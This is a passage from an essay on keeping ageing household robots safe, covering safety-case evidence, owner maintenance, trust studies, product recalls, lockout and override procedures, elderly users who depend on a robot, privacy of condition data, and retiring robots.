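| Accelerated ageing | How quickly parts wear | Leaves out hair, oil and long idle periods |
| Staged encounters | Worn robots don't harm dummies | Dummies don't behave like children |
| Fault injection | The robot responds safely to known faults | The list may be incomplete |
| Hours in homes | Failure rates in real use | Most of the robots are young |
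| Returned robots | Real wear at a known age | Small samples |

Good engineering evidence can make a modest number of test hours far more informative. Suppose design reviews and laboratory tests justify an 80% chance that the stop function is sound, with 0.1 dangerous failures per million hours, and a 20% chance that a hidden flaw raises the rate to 10 per million. A sound robot has a 97% chance of running for 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, while a flawed one has a 5% chance. If no such failure occurs, the chance that the robot is sound rises to about 99%, after a tenth of the hours that the simple formula requires.

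This result depends on the starting figure. If the engineers could justify only 50%, the chance would rise to 95%. If the flaw appears only in old brakes, testing new robots for 300,000 hours would leave the 80% almost unchanged, because flawed robots would pass as easily as sound ones.

Several weak sources of evidence can support each other only if they don't share a weakness. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a flaw. If they are independent, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand. But if all three use the same baby dummy, and there is a 5% chance that it looks nothing like a real baby on the robot's camera, the chance that all three miss the flaw is at least 5%. Adding a fourth test with the same dummy would barely help, while a few hundred recordings of real babies, made with the robot parked, might help a lot.

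The maker writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, and a long document full of diagrams can make a missing test harder to notice. An independent reviewer should therefore have access to the failed tests and the returned robots, and should look for realistic ways a baby could still get hurt. The safety case should also cover robots only up to the age supported by evidence. If the oldest robots inspected have 6,000 hours of wear, it does not yet cover one with 8,000.

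## Maintaining, restricting and retiring robots in homes

A safety case usually assumes that someone maintains the robot. In a factory, a technician does this with a checklist, but in a home it falls to whoever notices a problem, such as a dirty camera. Since ISO 13482:2014 assumes proper maintenance, the protection it provides depends partly on how well families maintain their robots.

### How much maintenance households do

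*How to properly clean and maintain your robot vacuum* (Wall, 2024) lists the parts that need attention: the dustbin, filter, brushes, wheels, charging contacts, cameras and other sensors. Regular care matters more in homes with pets. A robot with an arm also has brakes and a gripper to maintain.

Figures on how often owners clean a robot's sensors are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from ordinary vacuum cleaners. *Design, Dirt and Disposal* (Harmer, Cooper and colleagues, 2019) sorted British users into four types, from "Spartan" to "Manic" cleaners. All four did little maintenance, though the keener cleaners did significantly more. Users said that easier maintenance would do most to make their machines last. In a British survey of 500 people reported by the news site edie, 44% had thrown out a vacuum cleaner as "inefficient" without doing basic maintenance such as cleaning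 the filter. Cooper worked on both projects, so they may share data.

A blocked filter at least weakens the suction, which the owner can feel. A greasy camera gives no such hint.

Smoke alarms are a closer comparison, because they also protect people without doing anything visible. In an American survey reported by the Northern Plains Independent, 16% of households that believed all their alarms worked had at least one with a fault, and 23% of households didn't know how to maintain them. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) found that the battery was missing or disconnected in 46% of fires in which an alarm was present but didn't operate. Nuisance alarms were the main reason people had disconnected them. People could easily disable a robot that gives too many false warnings for the same reason.

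According to NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, battery-powered alarms operated in 81% of fires large enough to trigger them, and mains-powered alarms operated in 94%. The homes may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that safety devices are more reliable when they don't depend on the owner's memory. A dock with a soft brush that wiped the robot's camera every night would probably keep it cleaner than a monthly reminder to the owner would.

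### Whether seeing a failure makes people careful

Owners may keep trusting a robot after watching it fail. Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, had a robot guide 26 people to a room, and half of them saw it navigate badly. When the researchers staged a fire with smoke and an alarm minutes later, all 26 followed the robot.

In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem and colleagues (2015) tested 40 people in a house with a robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. People rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy, but its mistakes had little effect on whether they complied with odd requests, such as pouring orange juice into a plant.

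The encounters in these experiments were short and supervised by a researcher, and participants may have assumed that nobody would let the robot hurt them. A family whose robot has already hit the dog may react differently. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that warning a grandmother about a robot's weak brake will make her step aside.

People may also be more willing than designers fear to accept a robot that refuses a job. In *REX* (2024), a study of how robots should recover from failures, a robot tried to open a door despite its limitations and spilled groceries. Participants found the attempt inappropriate and unhelpful.

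### Recalls of home robots

The clearest example of a recall caused by an ageing part involves two Husqvarna robot lawn mowers, the Automower 435X AWD and 535 AWD. Their charging method wore out the batteries faster than expected, and a worn battery could short-circuit, overheat or catch fire, according to the ACCC's *Husqvarna Australia Pty Limited — Husqvarna Automower 435X AWD and Automower 535 AWD*. The American recall covered about 1,400 mowers. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022) lists five reports of overheating, including two fires, and no injuries.

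Husqvarna changed the charging method through a software update and gave a free battery to American owners whose mowers had passed 1,200 charging cycles. A mower that charges three times a day reaches that number in 400 days, so some owners would have had a worn-out battery in a mower they still thought of as new.

A second update made the mower monitor its own battery. Husqvarna explains in *Important safety information regarding Automower* that owners now get a warning well in advance, and that if they ignore the warnings, the mower eventually stops working until it has a new battery. In Australia, the new battery was free only if the mower needed it within three years of the old battery's purchase.

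Husqvarna assessed the risk as low, but Martin reports in *Product recall* that Britain's product safety regulator found the mowers didn't meet electrical safety rules. Martin also counts all five incidents as fires.

Other recalls are weaker evidence about ageing. Moisture caused the fault described in CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023). Neither Health Canada's *Battery Pack Within Certain eufy RoboVac X8 Hybrid Vacuums* nor CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) explains why the batteries overheat.

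| Product | Units | Fault | Reports | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husqvarna mowers | About 1,400 (US) | Battery wears out early | 5, including 2 fires | New software, and a new battery after 1,200 cycles |
| STIHL mower docks | About 2,700 | Moisture shorts a circuit board | 8, including 2 fires | Free repair at home |
| Eufy vacuum batteries | Up to 240 (Canada) | Battery overheats | None in Canada | Free battery |
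| Wybot pool cleaners | About 5,000 | Battery overheats | 10, with 9 cases of property damage | Free new robot |

Some recalls are for problems other than wear. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) covers about 32,660 pool cleaners recalled because of a faulty power adapter. Another CPSC notice (2008) covers about 530 robot mowers whose blades kept turning when someone lifted them.

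None of these notices lists a worn brake, bumper or camera as a cause. Such accidents may be rare, or they may be reported less often because a fall over a robot, unlike a fire, often leaves no clear evidence of its cause.

A recall also has to reach people. In 32 recalls studied by CPSC, only about 25% of the consumers believed to be using the product contacted the company. At that rate, about 350 of the 1,400 American mower owners would have responded. CPSC notes that some people keep using a product more carefully after hearing about a recall, so the response rate probably understates how many people heard. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives a correction rate of 65% across 865 recalls, but this includes stock that makers and shops still held. Direct notices to customers worked best. A connected robot has an advantage because the maker can send the notice to the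 machine itself.

### A procedure for a home without a technician

The mower's sequence of early warning, deadline and lockout is a reasonable model for the example robot. When a test finds a weak brake, the robot immediately moves to a lower operating level, then confirms the result before asking anyone to pay for a repair visit. It then tells the household what it has stopped doing, what needs repair and by when. A message such as "The brake is weak, so the robot is driving slowly. It needs new pads by 14 May" is more useful than an error code. The message should appear on the robot as well as on a phone, since the phone may belong to a son in another city.

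The maker needs the robot's serial number, software version, hours of use, test results and current operating level to send the right part and to notice if hundreds of brakes are weakening at the same age. Husqvarna used its mowers' connections to find which ones needed new batteries and told other owners they could keep mowing.

A robot should return to full service only after proof of repair, and a receipt for a new part is weak proof. The Eufy recall included replacement battery packs sold separately, so an owner could have replaced a sound battery with a dangerous one. The robot should check the new part's serial number against current recalls, then test the whole function that depends on the part.

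| Fault | Who may lift the restriction | Proof needed for full service |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty camera | Any adult who cleans it | The camera passes its dock test |
| Weak gripper | The owner, for light, unbreakable objects | The gripper holds a test weight |
| Jammed bumper | Nobody before repair | Touching the dock triggers the switch |
| Weak wheel brake | Nobody before repair | Several full stops in an empty room |
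| Battery past its limit | Nobody before replacement | An approved battery that isn't under recall |

### Automatic restriction or the user's choice

The main reason to restrict robots automatically is to protect people who never agreed to the risk. ISO defines a "user" as either the operator, who can change the robot's settings, or the person who benefits from its work, so a visiting baby is not a user. An owner can accept the risk of a bruised shin for herself, but letting her accept the risk of a head injury to her grandson is much harder to justify.

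Manuals already leave many safety precautions to the owner. Husqvarna's manual for the 435X AWD mower tells owners to park the mower or switch it off when children or pets are in the work area, and not to run it with a defective guard or blade. It also suggests mowing when the garden is quiet, for example at night, which keeps the mower away from children but runs it when hedgehogs are active.

There are also good arguments for letting the owner decide. Many alarms will be false, and an owner may know that the kitchen floor was wet when the robot failed its stopping test. Adults already take other risks at home, such as climbing ladders and keeping large dogs, without a manufacturer's permission. The maker earns money from spare parts, so it has a motive to lock the robot earlier than necessary. An owner with no legitimate way to override a restriction may tape over a sensor, which is worse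 than a supervised exception.

On balance, it seems right to let owners override restrictions that mainly protect themselves or their belongings, but not when the fault could injure someone else. An independent repairer should be able to check a disputed lockout, so that the maker isn't the only judge.

### An older person who depends on the robot

Suppose an 86-year-old woman with mild dementia lives alone, and the example robot brings her water, meals and whatever she drops. If its brake weakens and it stops working and stays in its dock, it can't knock her over, but she may fall while carrying her own soup.

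Suppose the robot makes ten trips a day and the repair takes two weeks, so the repair period covers 140 trips. The risks per trip below are invented.

| Option | Chance of injury per trip | Over 140 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Robot drives at normal speed | 1 in 10,000 | 1.4% |
| Robot drives at 0.1 m/s | 1 in 50,000 | 0.3% |
| Robot stops and she fetches things herself | 1 in 2,000 | 7% |

With these figures, a complete shutdown is the most dangerous choice. It becomes the safest only if her own risk is below 1 in 50,000 per trip, as it might be for a steadier person. Slow deliveries are the best option here. They are practical because the worn robot stops within about 4 cm when moving at 0.1 m/s, and it could leave a covered cup on a table beside her chair while she stays seated.

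This exception wouldn't suit a failed camera, which sends the robot to its dock. A person would then have to bring the water.

The maker should ask at installation whether anyone depends on the robot, and record who will take over if it can't do its job. When the robot restricts itself, it should alert that person and keep trying until someone confirms. Its emergency call button should keep working even when the robot can't move. Wybotics promised to ship replacement pool cleaners within 15 days of receiving the old ones. Someone who relies on a robot to bring meals can't wait that long and needs a loan robot or a home visit within a day.

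An older person with memory problems may not understand a robot's warning that its brakes are worn, or may forget it by lunchtime. A short spoken instruction, such as "Please stay seated. Your drink is coming slowly", would help them more. The full explanation can go to their family or carer.

Sharkey and Sharkey, in *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, point out that a straitjacket in a padded room would keep almost anyone physically safe. They argue that carers must weigh safety against liberty and privacy, and warn against technology that takes away an older person's liberty without due process. They worry about robots that block or restrain people, but shutting down a robot can also confine someone who can't manage without it. A fair procedure would record the reason for the restriction, set a date for review and give the person or their representative someone to appeal to.

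### The privacy cost of condition data

Even routine maintenance data can reveal private details about a household. The times of the robot's trips show when the house is empty, a sudden rise in night-time deliveries to a bedroom suggests illness, and a log of slowdowns for a crawling baby shows that there is a baby in the home.

A robotics researcher quoted by 苏 recommends processing images on the robot wherever possible and collecting only what the task requires. For maintenance, a weekly summary would usually be enough. The maker needs to know that the robot took 36 cm to stop, but doesn't need the time of day or a video of the hallway.

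Most participants in *REX* put a robot's usefulness ahead of privacy, provided they knew the risks and kept control. They wanted to set limits at the start and be able to change them later. This is fair evidence of what owners want, but a person with dementia may be unable to give informed consent. Sharkey and Sharkey note that someone with Alzheimer's disease may forget the robot is there. They propose destroying recordings by default after any immediate medical use, unless the person consented while still able to.

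A family that refuses to send any data should still get a safe robot. The robot can run its tests and restrict itself offline, and the owner can read the results to a technician over the phone. The family would lose early notice of problems found in other homes.

### Second-hand robots and makers that close

A second-hand robot may arrive with worn brakes, a battery in unknown condition and settings chosen for a home without children. Its seller should be able to erase the maps and recordings but not the hours of use, the repair history or an active restriction. If those records are missing, the robot should start at the operating level that prohibits work near vulnerable bystanders and stay there until a technician has tested it.

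Health Canada reminds owners that Canadian law bans people from selling or giving away recalled products. Someone who buys a used robot at a garage sale is unlikely to know about a recall unless the robot checks for one when the new owner registers it.

Some makers close before their robots wear out. Neato Robotics, an American maker of robot vacuum cleaners, closed in 2023. Its parent company promised at least five more years of online service but ended it in 2025, leaving owners to start the machines by hand. Embodied, which made Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children, announced in December 2024 that it was closing and that Moxie would stop working without the company's servers. It later released software that let owners run a replacement server at home.

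If the maker of a 40 kg robot closes, there could be nobody to supply brake pads, fix security holes or issue recalls. For a small vacuum cleaner, losing the app is mostly a nuisance. A maker could prepare by keeping every safety test on the robot itself and by depositing its repair manuals, diagnostic software and part drawings with an outside body, which would release them if the company closed. Buyers should ask how long the maker guarantees parts and updates, and who takes over afterwards.

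### Ending a robot's working life

The example robot should be retired when nobody can restore a safety function, when its maker and any successor have stopped fixing dangerous software faults, or when it passes the age covered by its safety case. At two hours a day, it would reach a 6,000-hour limit in about eight years. New evidence from older robots could extend the limit, but an owner's impression that the robot still works well should not.

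The household needs months of notice before a robot is retired, where possible, especially if someone depends on it and has to get used to a new one. On the last day, a technician or a capable adult should lower the arm, erase the personal data and mark the serial number as retired, so that a later buyer can't simply switch the robot back on. The battery should go to a recycler instead of being stored with the robot, because some of the recalled Wybot pool cleaners overheated or caught fire when they weren't charging.
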